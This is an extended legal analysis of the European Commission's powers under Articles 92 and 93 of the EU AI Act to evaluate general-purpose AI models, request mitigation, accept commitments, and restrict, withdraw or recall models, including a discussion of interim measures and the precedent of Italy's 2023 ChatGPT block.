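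Providers cannot veto the Commission's experts. A provider that believes an appointed expert fails the criteria may send "reasoned observations", and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" the failure, which is a very demanding standard. The Commission may also end an appointment when a material change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, so a provider that showed only serious doubt would have to hope that the Commission shared it. The regulation provides for observations only after the Commission has appointed an expert, and it does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers them, so the expert may have seen the weights by the time the Commission accepts the provider's objection.

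Experts must keep the provider's business secrets confidential and maintain appropriate security protocols. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them, and can end the appointment of an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

### Models that are not on the market

The day after the powers became usable, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article drawing on Politico, similarly expected regulators to be able to step in just before a company releases a more powerful model. Article 92 does not settle this, because it refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The answer depends on whether an unreleased model counts as a general-purpose AI model under the Act and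 whether the Act applies to it yet.

The Act's definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. The preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), adds that the company must comply "when, following such activities, a model is placed on the market". On a plain reading, the duties begin with release. A New York Times report, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), gives much the same reading.

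The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start much earlier, with a model's lifecycle beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The law firm Freshfields connects this to passages in the Act's preamble under which providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks and protect the model throughout its lifecycle. The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model also supports the Commission's view, because it can arise before training ends, and it would be odd to make companies report a model so early if the AI Office could do nothing about it until release.

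Both readings have support in the Act, but the definition is in an article, while the lifecycle passages are in the preamble. The preamble can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, which the EU courts could reject.

The Commission has an easier case when the unreleased model is a new version of one already on the EU market. Because it treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, it could argue that the model on the market includes the version that the company will release next month. This argument would not work for a model from a fresh pre-training run. For information requests, the Commission can also argue that answers about unreleased models may help show how the company manages the ones it sells. That argument would not get it access to a newly pre-trained model, because Article 92 gives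 access to the model that the AI Office is evaluating, and that model must itself fall under the Act.

A model that a company uses only inside its own business raises a slightly different problem, because the company may never intend to sell it. The preamble's exemption for internal use covers only processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, as the European Commission also explains in an FAQ. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Suppose a company trains a model more capable than anything it sells and uses it to write most of its software. It could not easily claim to be merely developing or prototyping the model, but it could still argue that it never placed the model on the market, and the Act's definition of a provider depends on that step. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific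 research and development.

Stan's claim is therefore plausible for new versions of models already on sale and for systemic-risk models that a company means to sell in the EU, but doubtful for models that never leave the laboratory. No court has ruled on any of this. Even if the claim is right, the Act does not require a provider to get the Commission's approval, or wait for an evaluation, before it releases a model.

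The AI Office is interested in models that companies keep for internal use. On 27 November 2026 it announced an online workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators have employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether such evaluators should have access to internal-only models, training data and records of internal use, and how to resolve disputes about the scope of their work. The call does not present embedded evaluations as a use of Article 92, but the Commission would face many of the same questions if it requested the access that the implementing regulation permits.

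### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office's safety unit, which would do most of this work, is small, with 36 to 38 staff by different counts. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in July 2026, and tportal reported 37. According to a Commission official cited in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the safety unit had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team 34, out of 145 across the AI Office's six teams.

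The Commission may get more staff, but probably later than WTOP News suggested. Soares reports that the 38 additional posts are only a proposal and depend on the EU budget for 2027. They are easy to confuse with the AI safety team, which also had 38 members.

The unit, known as A3, has had trouble hiring and went without a permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse as its head. He is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience in AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads the work on AI safety, came from Google. Another member, Wout Schellaert, had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor but has since left the Commission. The Commission's practice is not to name junior officials, so outsiders can't really judge how technically skilled the unit is.

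The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and his work includes supporting model testing and evaluation (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can also appoint members of the 60-person scientific panel to an evaluation without a call for applicants. But panel members are part-time advisers, and a thorough test of an advanced model can take a team weeks.

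Critics think this is far too little. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, said that supervising the most powerful models requires more than 150 people, close to Pour Demain's recommendation. It attributed slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission must offer competitive salaries and secure contracts. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk.

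With so few people, the AI Office has to set priorities. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against devoting all the resources to cybersecurity and loss of control, and wants supervision to cover the whole range of risks.

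The Commission has not answered the criticism point by point. It says in its FAQ that the AI Office has established the "structures and competencies" needed to use its powers. Delescluse said at an event in London in early 2026 that his unit was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models and could request access to the models if necessary. Neither statement includes the number of models the unit could test at once. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, citing the new enforcement tasks, which suggests that it considers the current number too low. Outside experts can fill part of the gap, but the AI Office would still need staff who know what to ask of them and can tell whether the results are sound.

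The legal power to demand access is still an advantage over voluntary testing. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with much more experience of testing advanced models, relies on agreements with the companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes how fragile such agreements can be. The institute wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. There were also reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Article 92 contains no exception for a provider whose government objects to a test. But nobody knows how an American company would respond if the Commission asked for a model's weights and the US government told it to refuse.

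As of early December 2026, no evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known. Mätzler's 2 December account of the first months of enforcement describes information requests but no request for access to a model. OpenAI's offer in May was voluntary and came before the power applied. The Commission does not have to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way without the public knowing, though the member states' representatives on the Board should have heard of it.

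## When can the Commission require a provider to reduce a model's risks?

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 under Article 93(1)(a), and mitigation measures under Article 93(1)(b) if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. It can also settle the matter by making a provider's own commitments binding. By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly done any of these.

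### Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54

Articles 53 and 54 set out the basic duties of model providers. The Commission could therefore request that a provider publish a missing training summary, write a copyright policy, complete its technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. It would need some evidence that the provider had not met its duties, but it does not have to evaluate the model or send an information request first. Anyone can see that a training summary is missing, so the Commission could have used Article 93 in August 2026 to ask the companies concerned to publish one, but it chose to question them instead.

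The phrase "appropriate measures to comply" suggests that the Commission sets the result but leaves the method to the provider. For example, a provider without a copyright policy could write its own, and the Commission could object if the policy did not meet Article 53's requirements.

### The omission of Article 55

Article 93(1)(a) does not mention Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission can question providers about these duties, as it did in August 2026, and fine them for breaches. But under the wording of Article 93(1)(a), it cannot request that a provider comply with them.

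This matters most when testing the model would not reveal a breach. Suppose a company fails to report a serious incident. If the AI Office evaluated the model and found it no more dangerous than expected, the Commission could not request mitigation either. It could demand information under Article 91 and fine the company under Article 101, but neither power lets it require the company to set up a proper reporting system.

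| Breach of Article 55 | Compliance request under Article 93(1)(a) | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate testing | Only for missing documentation | Evaluation by the AI Office; fine |
| Unmitigated systemic risk | No | Mitigation request after an evaluation; commitments; fine |
| Unreported serious incident | No | Information request; fine |
| Weak protection against theft | No | Mitigation request if an evaluation raises the necessary concern; commitments; fine |

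The exception for documentation comes from Article 53, which requires the technical documentation for a systemic-risk model to describe how the provider evaluated the model and any adversarial testing. The Commission can request that a provider complete this documentation, and a company that had hardly tested its model would have little to put in it. Article 54 offers another indirect route, because a provider outside the EU must empower its representative to verify that the provider has fulfilled its duties, including those under Article 55. The Commission could insist that the provider give its representative this mandate, but it could not use Article 54 to request compliance with Article 55 itself.

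Article 93(1)(c), on restriction, withdrawal and recall, does not refer to particular duties. The Commission could therefore arguably ask a company to withdraw a model because of a breach of Article 55, but could not ask it to correct the breach. In practice, the Commission might get the company to correct the breach by warning that it would otherwise request a restriction.

No lawyer or official seems to have publicly explained the omission. Christoph describes Article 93 as allowing the AI Office to make a provider "comply with its obligations", without mentioning that Article 55 is missing. *Article 68k*, an online copy of the draft of Article 93 that member states' representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024, referred in point (a) to "Title VIIIa, Chapter 2", which contained the general duties of model providers. The systemic-risk duties were in a separate chapter. The omission therefore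 predates the final article numbers, so a renumbering mistake cannot explain it.

The drafters may have left Article 55 out because it includes the duty to mitigate systemic risks, so a power to request compliance with it would have let the Commission demand mitigation without an evaluation. But this does not explain why the Commission should be unable to request better incident reporting or security. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, also describes requests for measures as a way to enforce "the obligations" of model providers, without an exception for Article 55. Perhaps the drafters thought of Article 55 mainly as a duty to mitigate risk and assumed that point (b) would cover it.

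The Commission could ask a court to read point (a) more broadly in light of the preamble. It would probably struggle to persuade the court, because a provider can be fined for ignoring a request, and EU law requires penalties to have a clear legal basis.

### What counts as a "serious and substantiated concern"?

The Commission can request mitigation under point (b) without showing any breach. A provider may have followed the Code of Practice in every detail and still have to add safeguards, because the test concerns the risk that the model poses. The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern" and no court has interpreted it, but the wording of point (b) contains several conditions:

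- The concern must arise from an evaluation under Article 92. A qualified alert, a press report or the company's own admission is not enough, though any of these could lead the AI Office to evaluate the model.
- A "concern" relates to what may happen. The Commission does not have to prove that the model has harmed anyone.
- "Serious" could describe the severity of the possible harm or the strength of the suspicion. The Commission would be wise to show both.
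- "Substantiated" implies evidence and reasoning that others can check. This is more than the "reason to suspect" that the scientific panel needs for an alert.
- "Systemic risk" has the Act's narrow meaning, so the danger must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A habit of inventing legal citations would probably not qualify, since much weaker models have it too.
- The Act does not define "at Union level". The phrase presumably excludes a risk that affects only one member state or only countries outside the EU.

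Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. One alarming answer would give the Commission a reason to investigate further, but only a weak case for requiring the provider to reduce the risk. The case would be far stronger if evaluators obtained such answers repeatedly, biologists confirmed that they were accurate, and the answers went well beyond what a novice could find online. It would also matter whether the evaluators tested the model with its normal safeguards. A test without them shows what the model can do, but the provider could reply that its customers never get such answers. That reply would be weaker if the model's weights were public or easy to steal.

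The Commission itself decides whether the evidence meets the threshold, and the EU courts can review its assessment afterwards. In technically complex cases, the courts usually leave the Commission some room for judgement. However, in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and capable of supporting the Commission's conclusions.

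*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is probably the best guide to how much evidence the Commission needs. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it feared that resistant bacteria could spread to people, and Pfizer argued that nobody had proved the danger. The court upheld the ban. It accepted that public authorities may act before the scientific evidence is conclusive, but it required a scientific assessment of the risk and ruled out acting on conjecture. "Serious and substantiated concern" appears to set a similar standard.

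Other EU rules use higher or lower thresholds. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, a national authority must "find" that a compliant high-risk AI system presents a risk before it can require measures. The "concern" in Article 93 seems to require less certainty. In merger control, the Commission opens an in-depth investigation when a deal raises "serious doubts". That threshold sounds similar to Article 93's, but the immediate result is more investigation. Under Article 93 the provider may have to change its product, so a court might well expect stronger evidence.

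Point (b) is not expressly limited to models already classed as posing systemic risk. The AI Office could evaluate a smaller model for compliance and find a systemic risk. But such a risk by definition comes from high-impact capabilities, so the Commission would also have good reason to designate the model as posing systemic risk.

### What mitigation could involve

The Act does not list mitigation measures. The Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security has examples, and the Commission would probably start with them, since several of the largest providers have signed the Code. A provider could:

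- remove dangerous material from the data used for training;
- train the model to refuse certain requests;
- monitor and filter what users send to the model and what it produces;
- give access only to vetted users at first, and to others once experience shows that this is safe;
- tighten security around the model's weights.

These measures differ greatly in cost. A company that runs its model on its own servers may be able to add a filter quickly. Removing material from a finished model's training data would usually mean training the model again at great expense. If the company has released the weights for download, it can't force people who already have them to use a filter.

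Because a measure must be "necessary and appropriate", the Commission should not ask for retraining if a filter would be enough. But the Act does not specify how much risk may remain. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act's requirements partly by the principle, used in safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A provider could then refuse a very expensive measure that hardly reduced the risk, but could not refuse a cheap and effective one merely because its competitors had not adopted it.

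A mitigation measure that limits access to vetted users is hard to distinguish from a restriction on the model's supply, which Article 93(1)(c) covers separately. The difference could matter in a dispute, because the Commission must evaluate the model before requesting mitigation, but point (c) does not require an evaluation.

The Code also contains organisational measures, such as Commitment 8, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses. It requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. The provider must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An evaluation of a model is unlikely to show that the provider has neglected these duties, so the Commission would struggle to demand organisational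 changes under point (b). A provider could still offer commitments to make them.

### In what sense is a "request" binding?

Article 101(1)(c) allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, from the Act's preamble, lists this failure among the infringements that should be subject to fines. The request is therefore binding in substance, even though Article 93, unlike Article 91 on information requests, does not expressly state that the provider must comply.

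The February 2024 draft used stronger wording. Under Article 68k, the Commission could "request providers to" and then, in point (b), "require a provider to implement mitigation measures". The sentence is ungrammatical, but "require" suggests that someone involved in the drafting thought of mitigation as an order.

Even so, the Commission cannot carry out the measure itself, because it has no means of installing a filter on a company's servers or retraining a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can begin the procedure for a fine. The fine may persuade the provider to comply, but the model stays as it is until the provider acts.

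Article 93 does not prescribe what a request for measures must contain, whereas an information request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The Commission would be unwise to leave these out, because it could hardly prove that a company had intentionally or negligently failed to comply if the company did not know what to do or by when.

A provider can probably challenge such a request in court without waiting for the Commission to impose a fine. The Act does not call the request a "decision", although it uses that word for the measure that makes commitments binding. But EU courts look at a measure's legal effects rather than its name, and the possibility of a fine is a strong sign that the request has such effects.

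### Commitments

A provider may be able to avoid a request for measures by offering commitments. Under Article 93(3), only the provider of a systemic-risk model can do this, and only during a structured dialogue, which it has no right to. The commitments must be to implement mitigation measures against a systemic risk at Union level, so a provider cannot use them to settle a copyright dispute.

If the Commission is satisfied with the commitments, it may make them binding by decision and declare that "there are no further grounds for action". It can do this without having evaluated the model or raised a serious and substantiated concern, which makes commitments attractive to an AI Office with few people to run tests. Commitments can also fill part of the gap left by Article 55. For example, a provider could commit to protecting its weights better, as long as the measure addressed a systemic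 risk.

Voluntary improvements do not automatically become binding. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report by Rapporteur that the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the recent incidents. The companies could later drop any new safeguards they described in their replies. The Commission could make those safeguards binding under Article 93(3) only if the companies offered them as commitments in a structured dialogue.

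The Commission already uses commitments under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the app's risks before the launch, particularly addiction among children. It also threatened to suspend the rewards programme, and TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok then offered to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. On 5 August the Commission made these commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement.

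The arrangement got the programme off the EU market in 105 days without the Commission having to prove its case, and TikTok avoided a possible fine. Christoph compares Article 93(3) to the similar procedure in competition law, and thinks it could produce real results without years of litigation. A provider of an AI model would also benefit from making the offer because it could propose the safeguards it prefers. It knows far better than the Commission which safeguards would work on its model and what they would cost.

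But a provider can also promise too much. In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), which concerned commitments by the diamond company De Beers, the Court of Justice held that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may go further than what the Commission could have imposed. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies. A detailed commitment might also become a burden if the provider changes its model a few months later, because Article 93 has no procedure for revising commitments.

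If a provider breaches a commitment, the Commission is in a weaker position under the AI Act than under the DSA. The DSA expressly allows fines for breaching binding commitments. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with measures "requested" under Article 93, which may not cover a commitment that the provider offered. The Commission's implementing regulation lets it reopen fine proceedings that it has closed, and it might argue that the provider breached Article 55 by abandoning the mitigation. It must also take the commitments into account when setting the amount of any fine.

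An AI company's commitments would be harder to check than TikTok's. Anyone with the app could see whether TikTok had brought its rewards back, but the AI Office might need extensive tests to find out whether a model still refused dangerous requests. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Commission could reduce the problem by refusing to make a provider's commitments binding unless they included regular access for independent evaluators.

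## When can a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and can earlier steps be skipped?

Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. These are the most severe measures the Commission can take against a model, but the text published by the European Commission sets the same test for them as for every other measure in Article 93, that the request must be "necessary and appropriate". On that wording, the Commission could request withdrawal without first requesting information, evaluating the model or requesting mitigation, though it is less certain that the EU courts would allow this.

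### What the three measures mean

The Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying an AI system or a general-purpose AI model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, for money or for free. A restriction limits that supply. For example, the Commission could ask a provider to offer its model only to vetted customers or to hold back a planned release of the weights.

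*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted one of its own models in a similar way in June 2026. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got the same model under the name Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

The Act allows the Commission to request the withdrawal or recall of a model, but it defines both terms only for AI systems. According to the European Commission's text of Article 3(17), withdrawal means any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Under Article 3(16), recall means any measure aiming to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use when deployers (the organisations that use it) already have it. The Omnibus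 did not extend either definition to models.

A court would probably apply the definitions for AI systems to models by analogy. EU product law uses "withdrawal" and "recall" in much the same way, and without these definitions neither measure would have a clear meaning for models. The court's choice of definition for "recall" would matter. In the Commission's original 2021 proposal, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, recall meant only the return of a system to its provider. The final Act added taking the system out of service and disabling its use. This suits software much better, because a customer who returns a file may still have copies of it.

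The definition also assumes that the product has gone to deployers, but many models go to companies that build them into their own products. Recalling a model could mean disabling only those companies' copies, or also the products they have already sold. The Commission could avoid most of this uncertainty by describing exactly what it wants the provider to do. Otherwise, a provider facing a fine for ignoring a "recall" could object that it had to guess what the word meant.

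### Can the Commission go straight to withdrawal?

Article 93(1)(c) can be read either as a free-standing power, limited only by proportionality, or as a last resort, available only after requests for compliance or mitigation have failed.

The wording of Article 93 favours reading point (c), which covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, as a power that doesn't depend on earlier steps. The legislators made mitigation under Article 93(1)(b) depend on an evaluation but attached no such condition to point (c). They also set out a sequence in Article 79, which deals with risky AI systems. A national authority first evaluates the system and gives the company a period in which to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority bans or restricts the system only if the company does not do enough. Article 93 has no such stages. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes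 that a structured dialogue usually comes before a measure. That may turn out to be true in practice, but the Act makes the dialogue optional.

The main argument for a last resort is that, under a free-standing power, the Commission would need an evaluation before it could ask a provider to add a filter, but not before it could ask the provider to take the model off the market. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. If those tests had revealed a serious danger, a free-standing power would have let the Commission rely on them to request withdrawal. It could not have relied on them alone to request mitigation, because they were not evaluations under Article 92. A provider would argue that the legislators cannot have intended this.

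Proportionality also counts against an early withdrawal. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in cattle, the Court of Justice held that an authority with a choice between several suitable measures must take the least onerous one. The word "necessary" in Article 93 suggests the same requirement. The Act's preamble also presents the three market measures as ways of enforcing providers' obligations, which suggests that they should at least require a breach. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a court would want good reasons before accepting that a company had to stop selling its main product.

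None of this sets a fixed order of steps. Proportionality requires the Commission to consider milder measures, but not to try each one first. The Commission can probably skip earlier steps if it can explain why they would not work. Its evidence could come from the provider's documents, incident reports or outside tests. The Commission would be rash to defend a withdrawal in court with less evidence than point (b) requires for a milder measure such as a filter.

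The Commission could most easily justify skipping steps when delay would make the harm irreversible. If a provider is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, a request for mitigation that arrives a week later is nearly useless. A provider that refused to let the AI Office test its model, or announced that it would add no safeguards, would also weaken its own case for a gradual approach. Point (c) also covers models without systemic risk, so the Commission could in theory ask a small company to withdraw a harmless model because it had no copyright policy. This would almost certainly be disproportionate, since the Commission could ask the company to write one instead.

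The Commission publicly describes the power as a last resort. According to Cornelißen, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised recalls in connection with specific incidents. The phrase "extreme cases" does not appear in Article 93, and a spokesman's remark does not bind the Commission.

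### Three ways of supplying a model

The effect of a market measure depends greatly on how the provider supplies the model.

| How the provider supplies the model | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an API | Access for vetted customers only, or fewer functions in the EU | No further access for EU customers | Much the same as withdrawal, because customers hold no copy |
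| As part of other firms' products | No new licences, or licences only for certain uses | No further supply to firms that build on the model | Those firms disable or replace the copies they hold |
| As weights to download | A licence that excludes certain users or uses | The provider removes the files | The provider asks people to delete their copies |

**A model served by API** is the easiest to restrict or withdraw, because it never leaves computers that the provider or its cloud partners control. The best example is from the United States, where the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

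The Commission's task would be easier, since its measures would apply to the EU market and companies can already block users by location. Some people would avoid the block with a VPN, which disguises their location. The Commission would also have to specify whether a withdrawal covered existing customers as well as new ones. The Act's definition of supply "for distribution or use" suggests that a provider supplies the model for as long as it gives customers access, so a withdrawal should cover both.

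**A model built into other firms' products.** Suppose a software company uses a model through an API to summarise patients' records for hospitals. If the provider cuts off access, the company's product stops working, even though neither the company nor the hospitals have done anything wrong. PPC Land (2026) makes the same point about marketing campaigns that depend on other companies' AI tools.

If the software company runs its own licensed copy, the provider may have no way to switch it off. Article 93 applies only to providers of models, so the Commission could not use it to order the software company to remove the copy. It would have to rely on the provider to enforce its contract, or on the separate powers over AI systems, which mostly belong to national authorities. Perez warns that stopping an AI system abruptly can itself cause harm. A hospital that lost its software overnight would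 be an example. The Commission could reduce the damage by setting a period for customers to switch to another model. Cornelißen advises development teams to prepare for this by building products that let them change the model through configuration alone.

If people have already downloaded a model's weights, the provider can take the files off its own website and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same. It cannot delete the copies on other people's computers, or the new versions that others have made by fine-tuning them. It could restrict the licence for future downloads. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2, for example, gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the versions that handle images. People could still run the files in breach of such a licence, although doing so can be unlawful.

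The provider might still have complied with a recall even if copies survived. The Act defines recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return or disabling, so by analogy an honest effort could be enough for a model. The Commission may also fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent failure, and failing to do the impossible is unlikely to count as negligence. The weakness of recall in this case is the strongest argument for letting the Commission act before the weights are released.

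### Interim measures

The Commission has given itself a faster route. Under Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, it may order interim measures by decision, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There are four conditions:

- The matter must be urgent.
- The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The damage does not have to be irreparable, as it does for interim measures in EU competition law.
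- The Commission must have made a prima facie finding of infringement, which means that the evidence points to a breach of the Act before a full investigation.
- The Commission must not yet have opened formal proceedings for a fine.

Unlike a request for mitigation, an interim measure therefore requires an apparent breach. The Commission cannot impose one on a provider that has followed all the rules, even if its model turns out to be dangerous. It may also be unable to impose one over many older models until their grace period ends in August 2027. However, the breach can be of any obligation in the Act, including those in Article 55, which Article 93(1)(a) does not cover.

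Suppose a company plans to release a new version of its most advanced model on Monday. On the Friday before, an employee sends the AI Office documents showing that the company skipped its tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons. That looks like a breach of Article 55, the possible harm is serious, and an evaluation would take weeks. The Commission could order the company to hold back the new version during the investigation. If the model were entirely new, the company could argue that its duties begin only at release, so it had not yet broken any.

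The regulation does not set a maximum duration for an interim measure or specify what happens to it once the Commission opens proceedings. Uuk (2026) called limiting interim measures to the period before proceedings "an arbitrary constraint" in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, interim measures are available only once proceedings are under way. Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that it could use interim measures against models already on the market.

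The Commission changed neither point in the final text. The wording probably covers models already on sale anyway, because "making available" includes all supply, whereas the Act uses "placing on the market" for the first supply. Once proceedings were open, the Commission would have to use a request under Article 93(1)(c) instead.

### Did the Commission have the power to create interim measures?

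The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. The European Commission based its regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which require it to adopt detailed rules. According to the text published by the Commission, Article 92(6) covers the arrangements and conditions for evaluations, including how to select and involve independent experts, and Article 101(6) covers arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine.

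An order to keep a model off the market does not fit easily under either article. It isn't part of an evaluation, and the Commission can issue it without holding one. It is also hard to see as an arrangement for fine proceedings, because the Commission must issue it before they open and it does not protect the provider. The regulation does not explain how the order relates to either article. Its preamble does not discuss interim measures, and Article 1, which lists what the regulation covers, omits them.

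EU case law makes the problem worse for the Commission. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), on an EU jobs network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), on the surveillance of sea borders, it held that the EU legislature must be involved in making rules that give officials powers to interfere substantially with fundamental rights. A provider would surely cite both cases, although a ban on selling a product is a different kind of interference. The provider would add that when the legislature wanted the Commission to be able to impose interim measures, it wrote that power into the law itself, as it did in the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the main regulation on competition procedure.

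The Commission could plausibly argue that Article 93(1)(c) already allows it to request withdrawal, so Article 5(3) creates no new power and only adds conditions for urgent cases. However, Article 93 refers to requests while Article 5(3) refers to orders, and the Act does not authorise implementing rules for Article 93.

The Commission's better answer is *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which a British camera shop complained that the manufacturer Hasselblad had stopped supplying it. The competition rules of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court held that the Commission could take them in urgent cases, because it might otherwise use its power to end infringements too late. The Commission could argue that its power to request withdrawal also implies a power to take interim measures. But the Court required, among other conditions, that such measures be temporary and prevent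 serious and irreparable damage or a situation intolerable for the public interest, and Article 5(3) does not expressly require the measures to be temporary.

Early commentary on the draft hardly touched on this question. Uuk strongly supported interim measures, citing the precautionary principle, but did not examine their legal basis. PPC Land called the power "particularly notable", and CMS mentioned it in a single sentence. PPC Land also reports that the business association AI & Partners objected to the lack of any way to contest the terms of access to a model before complying, but that objection did not concern interim measures. The member states' representatives on the AI Committee approved the regulation, but their approval cannot make up for a missing legal basis.

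Article 5(3) seems vulnerable. The Commission could reduce the risk by issuing a request under Article 93(1)(c) at the same time as the interim measure. The request might survive even if the interim measure were struck down. It would also make a fine easier to impose, because Article 101 lists failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 as a ground for a fine but does not mention interim measures.

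By early December 2026, no interim measure and no request for restriction, withdrawal or recall was publicly known.

### Italy and ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known case of an AI service leaving an EU country under regulatory pressure predates the AI Act. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response.

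On 11 April the authority set out what OpenAI had to do to have the order lifted. OpenAI published more information about its use of data, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after four weeks offline in Italy, while the authority's investigation continued.

The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which works quite differently from Article 93. The GDPR expressly allows a national authority to impose a temporary or permanent limit on the processing of personal data, including a ban. The Italian authority did not have to show that the model was dangerous, and it did not order OpenAI to withdraw the model. Blocking the service was the obvious way for OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The order covered one service in one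 country, so Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy. Under the AI Act, the Commission could ask a provider to withdraw the model itself from all 27 member states.

Still, the Italian case suggests that a company can leave a market and return quickly if it knows what the regulator wants. Something similar happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The company trained a classifier to block the technique that had worried the US government, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

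The AI Act has no procedure for bringing a model back. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI governance and found that none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The Commission could fill this gap in an individual case by stating in its request which changes would allow the model to return.

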